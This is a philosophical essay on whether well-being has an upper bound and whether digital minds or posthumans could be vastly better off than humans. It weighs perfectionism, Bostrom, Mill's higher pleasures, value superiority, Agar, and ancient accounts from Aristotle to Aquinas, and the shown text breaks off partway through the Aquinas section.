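If the standard of perfection for a digital mind comes from its creator's intentions, engineers can make perfection as easy to reach as they like. They could create a mind for the sole purpose of having a red button pressed, and it would be perfect once that happened. But it is doubtful that a maker's purpose determines what is good for the being itself. Suppose a couple have a child because they want someone to take over the farm. Their plan doesn't make farming the child's good, and she isn't a failure if she turns out to be happier and more talented as a musician. It isn't clear why a digital mind with interests of its own should be any different.

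Training is the process by which engineers gradually adjust an artificial system until it does well by some measure. Doing well by that measure isn't necessarily good for the system, although training might seem a better guide to its well-being because it shapes the mind. Human evolution also favoured traits mainly according to how much they helped our ancestors to reproduce, and nobody thinks that people flourish in proportion to how many children they have. Similarly, if training rewarded a mind for pleasing its users, that would help to explain why it had certain abilities, but it wouldn't follow that pleasing users was good for it.

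The best place to look for a digital mind's nature is therefore probably its own capacities. Prinzing, for example, thinks that humans are biological organisms, emotional beings, rational agents and social beings, and that this is why health, happiness, successful pursuit of our goals and close relationships are good for us. A digital mind might be a rational agent and a social being without being a biological organism. It could then share some of our goods but have no need of bodily health.

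We would still have to decide which capacities belong to a digital mind's nature and which it merely could have. Vallentyne distinguishes a capacity, which one can exercise now, from a potential, which one could exercise only after developing the capacity. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piano piece, but only a few have the capacity. The distinction is less clear for a digital mind if engineers could give it new abilities in an afternoon. The mind may always be far from complete if its nature includes everything engineers could add, but it may already be complete if only its present abilities count.

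For animals, the Rethink Priorities report deals with this problem by limiting a being's capacity for welfare to the normal variation among typical members of its species. Even if engineers could create a pig with far greater pleasures than any creature has ever had, an ordinary pig's capacity for welfare would be the same. But digital minds may have no natural species and no normal variation. Engineers could build a mind that was the only one of its kind, and if its kind is defined by exactly the characteristics it has, it is automatically a perfect specimen.

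Grouping digital minds by model doesn't help much. If a company released a more capable version and we counted both versions as one kind, the older minds could become unfortunate as soon as the newer ones outnumbered them, like the ordinary chimpanzees in McMahan's example. If we counted each version as a separate kind, every upgrade would give a mind a new nature to fulfil. A mind that had completely fulfilled its old nature might then be worse off right after an upgrade, even though the upgrade took nothing away from it.

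These difficulties help to explain why Shulman and Bostrom find it unclear whether digital minds could flourish *radically* more than humans, although they expect them to flourish somewhat more. Most humans fall short of completely fulfilling their nature, so a digital mind that completely fulfilled its own would flourish somewhat more than most humans do. But to say that it flourished a thousand times as much as a flourishing human, we would have to compare how much there was to fulfil in each, and the idea of a telos provides no way to make that comparison.

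### Can perfectionists keep a shared bound?

The sceptic therefore faces a dilemma. If well-being is the share of its nature that a being has fulfilled, every kind has the same maximum, but very simple beings can reach it. A thriving oyster would then be better off than a human who fell slightly short of fulfilling human nature. If well-being is how much a being has developed, humans can be better off than oysters, but digital minds may also be vastly better off than humans.

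Perfectionists could exclude the simplest beings by restricting which natures count. McMahan says that calling a being unfortunate makes no more sense if it has no capacity for consciousness than if it is a plant. A consciousness requirement would exclude redwoods, thermostats and perhaps oysters. But it wouldn't exclude dogs, and a dog with a complete canine life would still be as well off as any human could be.

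A stronger restriction counts only rational natures. Humans and digital minds might then belong to the same kind, since both could be rational agents, and a complete rational agent would be one that reasoned and chose well, whatever its size or speed. Neither a dog nor a mind that cared only about a red button would qualify, at least if choosing well requires some choice of ends. This is probably the sceptic's best version of perfectionism, because it gives humans and digital minds the same maximum, one that isn't obviously too easy to reach. It also resembles Aristotle's view that happiness is complete and lacks nothing.

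However, if someone who reasons well about a thousand sciences is no better off than someone who reasons equally well about one, then knowledge and achievement add nothing to a life beyond the amount needed for good reasoning, which most perfectionists would not accept. If the first person is better off, then rational natures can also be more or less developed, and the bound disappears again. The restriction also leaves out dogs, whose lives surely can go well or badly for them. If their well-being depends on something else, such as pleasure, perfectionists must explain why the same thing doesn't matter for humans and digital minds.

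Some perfectionists might say that flourishing in one kind can't be compared with flourishing in another. A fully flourishing human would then be neither better off, worse off nor as well off as a fully flourishing digital mind. This would explain why radically superhuman flourishing is so hard to describe, and it would avoid the conclusion that oysters are as well off as we are. It wouldn't give the sceptic a shared upper bound, but it would rule out the claim that digital minds are *vastly* better off than humans by the standard of flourishing.

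But we do seem able to compare a being's life before and after its capacities change. Russell would be worse off after his stroke, and the Superchimp after its brain damage, however content they were. Suppose engineers enhanced a digital copy of the vet in thousands of small steps, each of which let her understand slightly more and share slightly more of her friends' lives. If each step made her better off, it would be strange if the first and last states couldn't be compared. A defender of incomparability would have to say that comparison fails at some step, and there may be no natural place for this.

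A perfectionist could also stop basing well-being on a being's nature and say that some things are worth having for any being that can have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "objective goods" perfectionism, and some versions aren't specifically about humans. A perfectionist who takes this view doesn't have to decide what kind of being a digital mind is. But they also give up the idea that well-being has a limit because a being can fully realize its nature, so any limit would have to come from the goods themselves or from how they combine.

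Von Kriegstein raises a wider doubt about using human nature to settle questions about well-being. Perfectionists often defend their view by pointing out that it produces a plausible list of goods, and they adjust their account of human nature when it doesn't. But if our judgements about what is good for people determine what we count as human nature, human nature can't be independent evidence for those judgements. The same problem arises for an upper bound, because if we already think that understanding a thousand further sciences would make a life better, we are likely to revise any account of our nature on which a person could be complete without them. A perfectionist with independent reasons for accepting the theory could decline to make that revision. Hurka offers such reasons, but on his version there is always more of our nature to develop.

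## Whether minds with greater capacities gain access to greater goods

Knowledge, friendship, achievement and virtue are goods that humans have. Even if each of them has a limit and some people are close to it, a digital mind might be far better off than those people because it has other goods that no human has the capacities for. We may miss such goods in the way that a dog under a piano misses most of what the player gets from Mozart, even though it hears every note.

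### Bostrom's argument for posthuman goods

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defends a version of the idea that greater capacities give access to greater goods. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far greater than any present-day human could attain without new technology. The central capacities are the ability to stay healthy and active, cognition (which includes appreciating music, humour and mathematics), and emotion (the ability to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people). He is writing about enhanced humans, but the definition also covers digital minds with such capacities.

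He claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, though others would be wretched, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most of us. Only the first claim is about how well posthumans would fare. His case for it goes roughly as follows:

1. Minds with posthuman capacities could have thoughts, emotions and experiences that no human can have.
2. Within the human range, greater capacities tend to make a life better, and the people who have them are the best judges of this.
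3. It would be odd if this stopped being true at the top of the human range.
4. We can't imagine what goods beyond that range would be like, but we couldn't imagine them even if they were possible, so our failure is no reason to think that there are none.

Bostrom presents this as a plausibility argument. His evidence for the second step is that people with a gift for something, such as music, seem at least as eager to improve as people without it. Fame and money may explain some of this. To set them aside, he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints, and guesses that the most talented would still work at least as hard on their talents as the others would. Better cognition doesn't seem to lose value as people gain more of it, whereas a hundred dollars does much less for a millionaire than for a pauper.

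He admits that gifted people may have become gifted because they already cared so much, in which case their eagerness is little evidence of the gift's value. He also concedes in a footnote that it would be hard to determine whether each further gain in capacity is worth more or less than the one before. So the evidence gives some support to the view that a mind slightly beyond the human range would be better off than we are, but much less to the view that a mind with a thousand times our capacities would be *vastly* better off.

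Bostrom considers the possibility that emotional capacity has a highest possible excellence and that the people with the best emotional lives are already near it, which would support the sceptic. He doubts this because there may be valuable emotions that human brains can't produce. He compares us to children, who can't understand why adults make so much fuss about romantic love. The comparison shows that failing to see the point of something is poor evidence that it has none. But children can ask adults about love, and most later find out for themselves, whereas we have no testimony about posthuman emotions.

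The fourth step also draws on how much we haven't explored. Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and a sea stretching to the horizon, and suggests that such a large region probably contains great riches. The range of lives open to posthumans is likewise far larger than the human range, and Bostrom asks why anyone, "apart from a lack of imagination", would suppose that the best lives all fall within the human range.

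This is a good reply to someone who doubts that better lives exist merely because they can't think of any. It doesn't answer someone whose theory gives well-being a maximum by its nature, such as a proportionalist. On proportionalism, a posthuman who loves a kind of music we can't hear, and who gets everything else it wants, would be exactly as well off as Eve with her friends and her plain cooking. Antifrustrationists would also say that neither could be better off. So the argument matters mostly to hedonists, to list theorists, and to perfectionists who think more development is always better. For totalists about desires, posthuman goods are just further things to want, and their theory already had no upper bound.

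### What new goods would do to a bound

Suppose that the goods available to humans can add at most 100 in total to a life, and that the vet is at 80. If a posthuman good could add up to 50 more, the bound would rise to 150, and a mind at the bound would be nearly twice as well off as she is. A single new good that could add an unlimited amount would remove the bound. So would an endless supply of new goods if each could add another 50. But if the first could add 50, the next 25, the next 12.5 and so on, the total added could never exceed 100, and no life could exceed 200.

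These figures assume that well-being is the sum of the goods in a life. If a life is instead only as good as its scarcest good, adding a good to the list can't raise anyone's well-being, but it can lower it. If the list is the same for every mind and includes a good that no human can have, every human life scores 0 for that good and therefore 0 overall. Since the vet's life is clearly worth something, a defender of this rule has to either deny that there are any such goods or say that different lists apply to different minds.

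### Haydn and the oyster

New goods might also be better than any amount of ours. The idea that some goods are "higher" than others is best known from John Stuart Mill, who thought that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others, whatever their quantity. On his test, one pleasure is higher than another if competent judges, people who know both well, "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure" that they are capable of having.

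Roger Crisp illustrated the idea in his 1997 book on Mill. A soul waiting to be born has to choose between the life of Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn composes wonderful music, is cheerful and popular, and dies at 77. The oyster feels only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but it can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains 0.01, the oyster's total overtakes Haydn's after 7.7 million years. But many people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived.

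The oyster's simplicity is not the only thing that produces this judgement. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) quote a similar comparison by Parfit between a hundred years of extremely high quality and an endless life in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Parfit thought each day of the endless life would be worth living, but that the hundred years would still be better for him.

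Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call one kind of thing *weakly superior* to another if some number of the first is better than any number of the second. It is *strongly superior* if even one of the first is better than any number of the second. If years like Haydn's are superior in either sense to years like the oyster's, then there is a limit to how much well-being oyster years can add up to, because enough Haydn years have a finite value that no number of oyster years can exceed.

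Superiority therefore implies an upper bound only on what the lower good can contribute. An oyster that could do philosophy but knew only of oyster pleasures might notice that each extra million years added less to its life than the last. It might conclude that well-being has an upper bound and that very old oysters are close to it. It would be wrong, because Haydn's life is above that bound. If posthuman goods are superior to ours, we would make the same mistake by taking a limit on human goods for a limit on well-being.

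### Whether superior means vastly better

A superior good need not be infinitely better than an inferior one, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show with a deliberately artificial example. A single thing of one kind is worth 5. The first thing of another kind is worth 2, and each further one adds half as much as the one before, so any number of them is worth less than 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4. One thing of the first kind is therefore better than any number of the second, even though 5 is only a quarter more than 4. A digital mind could similarly have a good that was better than any amount of human goods, and still be only slightly better off than a human who had as much of the human goods as anyone could.

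There is also a reason to doubt that any goods are superior to others in this way. A long series of years of life could start with one of Haydn's and end with one of the oyster's, each only slightly worse than the one before. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first year in such a series is weakly superior to the last, then some year is weakly superior to the next, even though the next is only slightly worse.

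We can see why from a series of three items, A, B and C. Suppose some number of As is better than any number of Cs, but A is not weakly superior to B. Then some number of Bs is at least as good as those As, and therefore better than any number of Cs. This makes B weakly superior to C. In a longer series, we can repeat this reasoning until we reach two neighbours. The proof assumes that we can compare any two collections of items and that the relation "at least as good as" is transitive, though a similar result holds for a weaker relation even if some collections can't be compared.

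So somewhere between Haydn's life and the oyster's there would be two almost identical kinds of life, and enough years of one would be better than any number of years of the other. That is hard to believe if the only difference is, say, slightly less intense pleasure. One response is to give up superiority and accept that a long enough oyster life would be better than Haydn's. The other is to keep superiority and accept that it can hold between things that differ only slightly in value. In the example with 5, 3 and 2, two things of the first kind are worth 7.5, which is more than any number of the second kind, even though 5 is not enormously greater than 3. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that the second response may be more plausible for list theorists than for people comparing pleasures of similar intensity.

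The same reasoning applies to a series of tiny enhancements from the vet up to a posthuman. If posthuman lives are superior to ours, one of those enhancements takes her to a life that is superior to the one just before it. If we find this incredible, we must conclude that enough human goods could match any posthuman good, although no human may live long enough to have that many. If we accept it, superiority can be a small difference. In either case, posthuman lives could be vastly better than ours, but we can't infer that they are from the claim that posthuman goods are higher.

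### Agar on the goods that enhancement would take away

Mill's test is hard to apply to posthuman goods because no human is acquainted with both human and posthuman goods. Someone who became posthuman would be, but enhancement might change what they value as well as what they can appreciate. Nicholas Agar raises this worry in *Truly Human Enhancement*, which accepts moderate enhancement but rejects enhancement far beyond what is currently possible for humans. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he illustrates the worry with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people as they sleep. The victims wake with all their memories but with alien values. They assure everyone else that life is much better without rejection or failure, but they can no longer love anyone.

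People who remember love but can no longer feel it aren't competent judges. Bostrom describes a gradual transformation that takes away no existing capacities and lets the person still use them from time to time. He suggests these conditions to show how someone could survive becoming posthuman, but they would also produce better judges. If a woman who had changed in this way could still be moved by Mozart, and found the new music incomparably better, her opinion would count for a lot.

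Agar also distinguishes two ideals of enhancement, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions explains in *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014). On the objective ideal, a greater capacity is never worse for the person who has it, though later gains may matter less. The first 400 extra years of life, for example, may be worth more than the next 400. On the anthropocentric ideal, a greater capacity can be worse. A hundred extra IQ points might be good for someone but five hundred bad, because very great capacities could deprive them of goods internal to human activities. In chess, for example, planning a strategy is an internal good, while winning prize money is an external one.

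If the anthropocentric ideal describes how well an enhanced being fares, well-being would peak not far above the human level and then fall, which could support the sceptic. Agar imagines a chess player with a brain chip as powerful as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov. The player could compete with the computer but would miss Kasparov's experience of developing his talent over many years. This is a real loss, but a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people brilliant enough to find our problems boring could presumably find harder ones. Bostrom makes the same reply and adds that people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. For well-being to fall, the new activities would have to be worse than those they replaced, and the chess example gives no reason to expect that.

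Agar treats the two ideals as different ways of measuring the value of enhancement, not as rivals. That makes it harder to use the anthropocentric ideal as evidence of a bound. As a being becomes less like us, it may well have less of the goods that humans care about, even if its life keeps getting better for it.

Most of Agar's other arguments concern whether we should become posthuman. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, summarises several of them. Radically enhanced people might find their earlier lives so boring that they lost touch with them, and in effect killed off their past selves. Unenhanced scientists might no longer understand the best science. Agar also thinks we value athletic feats within human limits because we can engage with them properly, and that we should decide about enhancement by our present values, not by those we would have afterwards. Brennan replies that society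 could avoid most of these losses by enhancing people moderately, over many generations.

A mind that engineers build from scratch has no past self to lose or old values to betray. Bostrom makes a related point about an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs. It may be better to be Haydn than to be Bloggs, and Bloggs may agree, but it doesn't follow that turning into Haydn would be good for Bloggs, because Bloggs might not survive the change. He might also have promised his wife never to change so much. These are reasons for Bloggs to stay as he is, but they don't make Haydn any worse off.

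Some of these arguments even assume that posthumans could have better goods than ours. Davies (2016), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, notes that Agar wants us to avoid becoming alienated from our current sources of value even if enhancement would give us objectively better ones. Davies compares this with G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to keep existing valuable things rather than replace them with better ones. We could have such a reason even if the new goods were better, just as a parent may reasonably refuse to swap their child for a more talented one.

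Bostrom discusses the objection that a flourishing posthuman might flourish no more than a flourishing human, just as a thriving rhododendron thrives no more than a thriving clover. This objection measures a being's well-being by the standard of its own kind, so it faces the same difficulties that perfectionists face over oysters and dogs. Bostrom replies that a plant has interests only in a metaphorical sense, as a clock "needs" winding, whereas a person's interests depend partly on what they care about or would care about. He adds that if the human good is to develop our reason, greater cognitive capacities would help us achieve it.

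### Why the bound would be near the human level

Even if no new goods could raise the upper bound on well-being, it would be a suspicious coincidence if that bound were just above the level the luckiest humans have reached. Shulman and Bostrom similarly think it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient, although the most efficient minds needn't be the best off.

For example, suppose a mind's well-being is the square root of the number of units of resources it uses. With 100 units, engineers could run one large mind with a well-being of 10, or a hundred small minds with a well-being of 1 each, for a total of 100. The small minds produce more well-being per unit, but the large mind is better off, and there is no limit to how well off a mind can be if it is given more resources. If well-being is instead the square of the resources used, the large mind has a well-being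 of 10,000, so it also produces more well-being per unit than the small minds.

Shulman and Bostrom add that even if our brains were the ideal size, they might not have the ideal structure. Much of the human cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else. Engineers might therefore be able to build a mind of the same size that puts more of its resources into whatever matters for well-being.

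The suspicion about mind size also applies to the sceptic's bound. If humans are much better off than oysters and dogs but close to the highest possible level, then well-being rises with capacity from oysters to humans and abruptly levels off there. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that the quality of experience varies fairly continuously in several respects, such as how much a mind is aware of at once, which differs between a drowsy mouse and an alert human. If so, it is even harder to see why well-being should level off at human capacities.

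Shulman and Bostrom concede that the coincidence would be less surprising if our concept of well-being were anchored in human nature, since we would then expect flourishing humans to score highly. But a concept anchored in the nature of dogs would put contented dogs near the top for the same reason. Anchoring the concept this way makes the coincidence a result of how we measure well-being, and it leaves open whether digital minds could have something better that the measure omits.

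A perfectionist might instead say that rational agency is what matters, and that humans are near the top because we have it and other animals don't. This is a better explanation, since it appeals to a real difference between us and oysters. But if humans only recently crossed the threshold for rational agency, we might expect to be near the bottom of the range above it. To put us near the top, the perfectionist would have to explain why greater capacities make so much difference to a life below the threshold and so little above it.

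## Ancient accounts of happiness as complete and incapable of increase

Greek and Roman philosophers also compared human lives with those of the gods, beings with much greater powers. Epicurus and the Stoics thought that a wise human could be as happy as a god. Aristotle didn't, but even he described happiness as complete and lacking nothing.

### Happiness and well-being

The Greek word *eudaimonia* is usually translated as "happiness", but it doesn't mean a cheerful mood. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, reports that nearly everyone identifies it with living well and doing well. They disagree about what this involves, with some saying pleasure and others wealth or honour. Modern philosophers disagree about well-being in much the same way, which suggests that *eudaimonia* and well-being are the same topic.

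Aristotle claims that no ox or horse is happy, and that a boy isn't either, because he is too young for the activities in which happiness consists. Horses and boys can surely fare well or badly, so Aristotle seems to use "happy" for a life that meets a high standard, not for a position on a scale that includes every life. The word "adult" works in a similar way. An adult can't become more of an adult, but can still grow older. If happiness is like adulthood, a happy person might be unable to become happier but still able to become better off.

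### Aristotle on what happiness lacks

In the seventh chapter of Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the highest good must be final, meaning that we choose it for itself and never for anything else. It must also be self-sufficient, meaning that on its own it makes life "desirable and lacking in nothing". He thinks happiness meets both conditions. He adds that we don't count happiness as one good among others, since if we did, adding even the smallest good would make it more desirable.

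J. L. Ackrill took happiness to include everything that is good in itself, which explains why we can't improve it by adding a good from outside. On his reading, adding a good to happiness is like adding a coin to all the money you own, because the total includes the coin as soon as it is yours. Somebody else's total can still be larger, so Ackrill's reading doesn't imply that no life could be happier. That would follow only if a happy life had to contain every possible good, which no human life does.

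Other readers think Aristotle identifies happiness with a single activity that is better than any other good. They can take him to mean that happiness is the most desirable good when we compare goods one at a time, and that happiness together with a small extra good would be more desirable still. In that case the passage doesn't set a limit. This reading fits Book X, where the highest happiness is contemplation, or thinking about the truths most worth knowing. But it is hard to reconcile with an argument of Plato's that Aristotle accepts in the same book. Plato argued that pleasure isn't the good because adding wisdom makes a pleasant life more desirable, while nothing we add to the good can make it more desirable.

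On either reading, Aristotle allows that some people are happier than others. He thinks small pieces of luck make no difference, but many great ones make a life happier, and great misfortunes "crush and maim happiness". His example is Priam, the king of Troy, who lost his sons and his city in old age. A good man with Priam's luck would never become miserable, because he would never do anything hateful, but he wouldn't be blessed either.

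Aristotle thinks the gods are happier than any human. He finds it absurd to imagine them signing contracts, returning deposits or bravely facing danger. Since they must be doing something, he concludes that they contemplate. He says that humans are happy to the extent that they do the same, and that those who contemplate more fully are happier. But humans can't contemplate without a break, because they get tired and need food and company. Aristotle calls a life of pure contemplation "too high for man", though he thinks we should get as close to it as we can.

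Aristotle's account may therefore have an upper bound, if nothing could be better than contemplating the best objects without interruption. But only the gods reach it, and he gives no way to measure how far below them a philosopher is.

Aristotle is less clear than some of his successors about whether happiness increases with time. He says, against Plato's eternal Form of the Good, that lasting forever wouldn't make it any better, just as a white thing is no whiter for lasting longer than a day. He doesn't apply this to happiness, which he thinks requires a complete life, because one swallow does not make a summer. One reason seems to be that success can end in disaster, as Priam's did. This makes a reasonable length of life a condition of happiness, but it leaves open whether a person who had already lived a complete life would gain from another fifty years.

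In Book X Aristotle compares pleasure with seeing, which is complete at every moment. A temple is incomplete until the builders finish it, but the earlier parts of a pleasure already count as pleasure before the later parts occur. A mild pleasure is as complete in this sense as an intense one, so a complete pleasure isn't necessarily one that no other could exceed.

### Epicurus on the limit of pleasure

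Epicurus makes the stronger claim, in *Principal Doctrines*, written around 300 BC, that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. After that, bodily pleasure "only admits of variation". For example, water removes the pain of thirst, and a glass of good wine afterwards makes the pleasure different but no greater. Most hedonists think that pleasure can always be more intense, so Epicurus needs a special reason to deny this.

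Part of his reason is that there is no neutral state between pleasure and pain. Torquatus, the Epicurean speaker in Cicero's *De Finibus Bonorum et Malorum* (*On Ends*), illustrates this with a story about a statue of the Stoic Chrysippus holding out one hand. In the story, Chrysippus asks whether the hand, in its present state, wants anything. It doesn't, but it would if pleasure were a good, so he concludes that pleasure isn't a good. Torquatus replies that this refutes only people who think pleasure is always a positive thrill. If freedom from pain is itself the greatest pleasure, the hand wants nothing because it already has everything it could want.

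Denying a neutral state implies that a painless person has some pleasure, but not that they have the most possible. For that, Epicurus also has to assume that we measure pleasure by how much pain is absent. Pleasure then can't increase once all pain is gone, just as a room can't become quieter once it is silent.

Cicero rejects the comparison. In Book II of *On Ends*, he insists that there are three states: pleasure, pain and the absence of both. He accuses Epicurus of using "pleasure" for both the first and the third. Drinking when thirsty is a pleasure, he thinks, but no longer being thirsty is something else. This objection seems right. If "pleasure" means delight, Epicurus has given no reason why it should stop increasing when pain ends. If it means painlessness, it does have a limit, but then we need an argument that adding delight to painlessness does us no good. Tranquilists, who think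 that a state without craving can't be improved, try to supply one without calling that state pleasure.

Epicurus's conception of happiness is close to modern hedonists' conception of well-being, because it depends on how a person's life feels to them. His limit on happiness would apply to any being that can feel pain, however great its other capacities, and a human needs little to reach it. He reportedly said that with barley bread and water he could rival Zeus in happiness.

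### Whether unlimited time would hold more pleasure

Epicurus holds that an endless life would contain no more pleasure than a finite one, as we can see if we use reason to work out the limit of pleasure. Zeus therefore gains no advantage by living for ever. The body behaves as if its pleasures needed unlimited time, but a mind that understands their limit and no longer fears death can have a complete life without endless time. In the *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus adds that a right understanding of death makes our mortal lives enjoyable by removing the craving for immortality. He also says that a wise person seeks the most pleasant time rather than the longest, just as they choose the most pleasant meal over the largest.

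Cicero thinks Epicurus is inconsistent in holding that pleasure is the good but that a longer pleasure is no better than a shorter one. Someone who believes that virtue is the only good can say that a life is as happy as possible once virtue is complete. But Epicurus's reasoning about pleasure would also imply that a long pain is no worse than a short one. Yet he offers the consolation that severe bodily pain doesn't last long, which would be no comfort if duration didn't matter. Cicero also asks why Epicurus calls the gods eternal as well as happy, since eternal life would be Jupiter's only advantage over Epicurus.

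Epicurus could answer that he was talking about the height of pleasure. If a painless moment is already as pleasant as a moment can be, the moments of an endless life can't be more pleasant than those of a short one. Cicero could accept this and still think the longer life contains more pleasure. Epicurus's remarks about craving suggest a better answer. Perhaps a life is complete when the person living it needs nothing further, and more time can't meet a need they don't have. This answer makes the view more like antifrustrationism than ordinary hedonism. It also seems to give no reason to prefer a longer pleasant life, although Epicurus says the wise don't shun pleasure even when they no longer need more time.

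### The Stoics on virtue

The Stoics regarded virtue as the only good. They called things such as health and wealth "preferred", meaning worth choosing, but denied that they make anyone happier. Cato, who speaks for the Stoics in Book III of *On Ends*, compares their value, next to that of virtue, to the light of a lamp in sunshine, a drop of honey in the Aegean Sea, a penny added to the fortune of Croesus and a single step on the road to India.

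These images don't support his conclusion very well, because a penny does make Croesus slightly richer and a step does bring the traveller closer to India. In Book IV Cicero replies that we should separate additions too small to notice from those that are small but worth having. Someone who has lived pleasantly for ten years would gain from another equally pleasant month, although they would still have been happy without it. Cicero thinks bodily goods are more like the extra month than the lamp.

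Cato's comparison with a boot is better. If the merit of a boot is that it fits the foot, many boots are no better than few, and large boots are no better than small ones. The Stoics think the human good is likewise a kind of fit, in which a person's life agrees with reason and nature. Once the fit is perfect, having more of it or having it for longer does not make the life better. Opponents argued that long health is worth more than short health, so long wisdom must also be worth more than short wisdom. Cato replies that they might as well claim that a good death or a good childbirth is better if it takes longer.

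Seneca, a Roman Stoic of the first century AD, makes a similar point in his sixty-sixth letter, *On Various Aspects of Virtue*. He writes that nothing is straighter than the straight. Straightness has an intrinsic maximum, to use Plantinga's term, and a short ruler can be as straight as a long one. Seneca even draws support from Epicurus, whose highest good is a body without pain and a mind without disturbance. Seneca compares this state to a clear sky, which can't become brighter once every cloud has gone.

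In *On the Quality, as Contrasted with the Length, of Life*, Seneca applies this idea to a philosopher who died before reaching old age. He argues that a short life can be complete, just as a small man can. He wants us to measure lives "by their performance, not by their duration", and to value them like jewels, by weight rather than width. But a jewel can always be heavier, and someone with more time may perform more, so the comparison with jewels, unlike the one with straightness, doesn't give him the limit he needs.

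Since the Stoic limit depends only on how well someone reasons and lives, it is the same for gods and humans. In another letter, Seneca says that Jupiter is good for longer than a good man, but that a wise man doesn't think less of himself for that. The Stoic view resembles the version of perfectionism that counts only rational natures.

Most people, however, are far from the limit. The Stoics thought that a wise person might appear only once in several centuries, and that everyone else is unhappy. They also denied that people become less unhappy as they approach wisdom. Cato says that a drowning man just below the surface can no more breathe than one at the bottom, and that a puppy about to open its eyes is as blind as a newborn one. But the man near the surface has a better chance of being saved, and it is hard to believe that a nearly wise person lives no better than a thoroughly vicious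 one. Aristotle, by contrast, thought it plain that people can be more or less just or brave.

It is also hard to believe that a wise person under torture is as well off as one at home with their friends. Seneca holds that joy is no better than steadfastness under torture, since the two differ in their circumstances and not in their virtue. According to Cicero, the Stoics claimed that a wise man would choose a virtuous life with an oil flask over the same life without one, but would be no happier for having the flask. We would normally say that he chooses the flask, or a life without torture, because it is better for him. If the Stoics deny this, few people will accept their claim about well-being. Their claim is more plausible if they only mean that torture can't make a wise person's way of living less admirable. But then the limit is on how admirably someone can live, and well-being may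 depend on other things as well.

### Antiochus on the happy and the happiest life

Antiochus of Ascalon, who taught Cicero, accepted the Stoic view that virtue is enough for happiness but rejected the view that nothing else is good. He distinguished a happy life, for which virtue is sufficient, from the happiest life, which also requires bodily and external goods. Piso defends this position in Book V of Cicero's *De Finibus*. He holds that health and wealth are goods, but that virtue outweighs all other goods combined by so much that their weight would be imperceptible.

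In the *Tusculan Disputations*, a later dialogue, Cicero says he doesn't understand what a happy man needs to be happier, because a man who is missing something isn't happy. He reports Antiochus's answer that we usually name things after their greater part, so we call people strong, healthy or rich even if they lack some strength, health or wealth.

Cicero and Piso both seem to be right, but about different uses of "happy". If it means completely happy, Cicero's objection succeeds, and the happiest life is the only happy one. If it means happy enough to deserve the name, a happy person can become happier. The second use is closer to well-being, since it allows for lives above the threshold as well as below it. It doesn't follow that lives above the threshold can be vastly better than lives at it. If Piso is right that all other goods together are tiny beside virtue, virtue is superior to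 them in Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's sense, and the happiest life is only slightly better than the life of a virtuous person with no other goods.

However, Piso's claim about virtue's weight is difficult to defend when we compare a life with friends and health to one with decades of pain. Without that claim, the distinction between the happy and the happiest life doesn't settle how much better the happiest life is. Antiochus solves the problem of the man under torture by admitting that the man could be much better off, but making that answer more plausible also means allowing well-being to increase further beyond the happy life.

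### Plotinus on happiness and time

Plotinus gives the most direct ancient discussion of duration in a short treatise in the *Enneads* (third century AD), where he argues that happiness does not increase with time. He holds that happiness is always a present condition, so remembering past happiness adds nothing to it. If happiness grew merely with time, he reasons, we would always be happier tomorrow than today, and time would replace moral excellence as the measure of happiness.

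This argument seems to confuse a level with a total. A woman who earns the same wage every day has earned more by Friday than by Monday, but she isn't better paid on Friday. Someone who thinks that long happy lives are better can likewise accept that a person is equally happy each day and still hold that a longer life contains more happiness in total.

Plotinus also considers the objection that one person may have contemplated the truth for longer than another. He replies that if the first has come to see more deeply, they have gained something, but if not, "one glance would give all he has had". Another objection is that a long misery seems worse than a short one. Plotinus answers that long illnesses and sorrows are worse because they do more damage, so the sufferer's condition gets worse over time. Similarly, if happiness grows over the years, it is because the person's virtue has grown.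 This explains some cases well, but ten hours of steady toothache seem worse than one, even if the tooth is no worse at the end.

Plotinus's strongest reply is to the objection that if we add past days to the present one and call the total a longer time, we should add past happiness too. He thinks we can count past time only because time consists of parts that don't exist together, whereas happiness has to be actual. Past happiness no longer exists, so there is no larger quantity for anyone to have. One could answer that a life can be good as a whole even though nobody ever has all of it at once, just as a symphony can be beautiful although its notes don't all sound together.

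The limit rests on what Plotinus thinks happiness is. According to Danielle Layne's *Plotinus. Ennead I.5* (2024), a translation with commentary, he identifies it with a contemplative life that shares in the eternity of the divine Intellect. This eternity has no duration, so it can't be lengthened. Layne translates *eudaimonia* as "well-being" because Plotinus means the perfect condition of a person's highest part, whatever happens in their life, whereas Aristotle means a life well lived.

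Modern philosophers use "happiness" more broadly, to include how a person's life goes over time. Even if the perfect condition of the intellect has no duration, a person also has a life in time, with friends and projects that take years. Plotinus can exclude these from happiness, but to show that a longer life can't be better for someone, he would also have to show that nothing in their life in time can benefit them.

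### Aquinas on degrees of happiness

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked in his *Summa Theologiae* whether one man can be happier than another. He began with the arguments against his own view. One is that happiness is the supreme good, and nothing can surpass what is supreme. Another is that happiness is a perfect and sufficient good that brings a person's desire to rest. If anything were still missing, the desire wouldn't be at rest, and if nothing is missing, it seems that nobody could have anything better.

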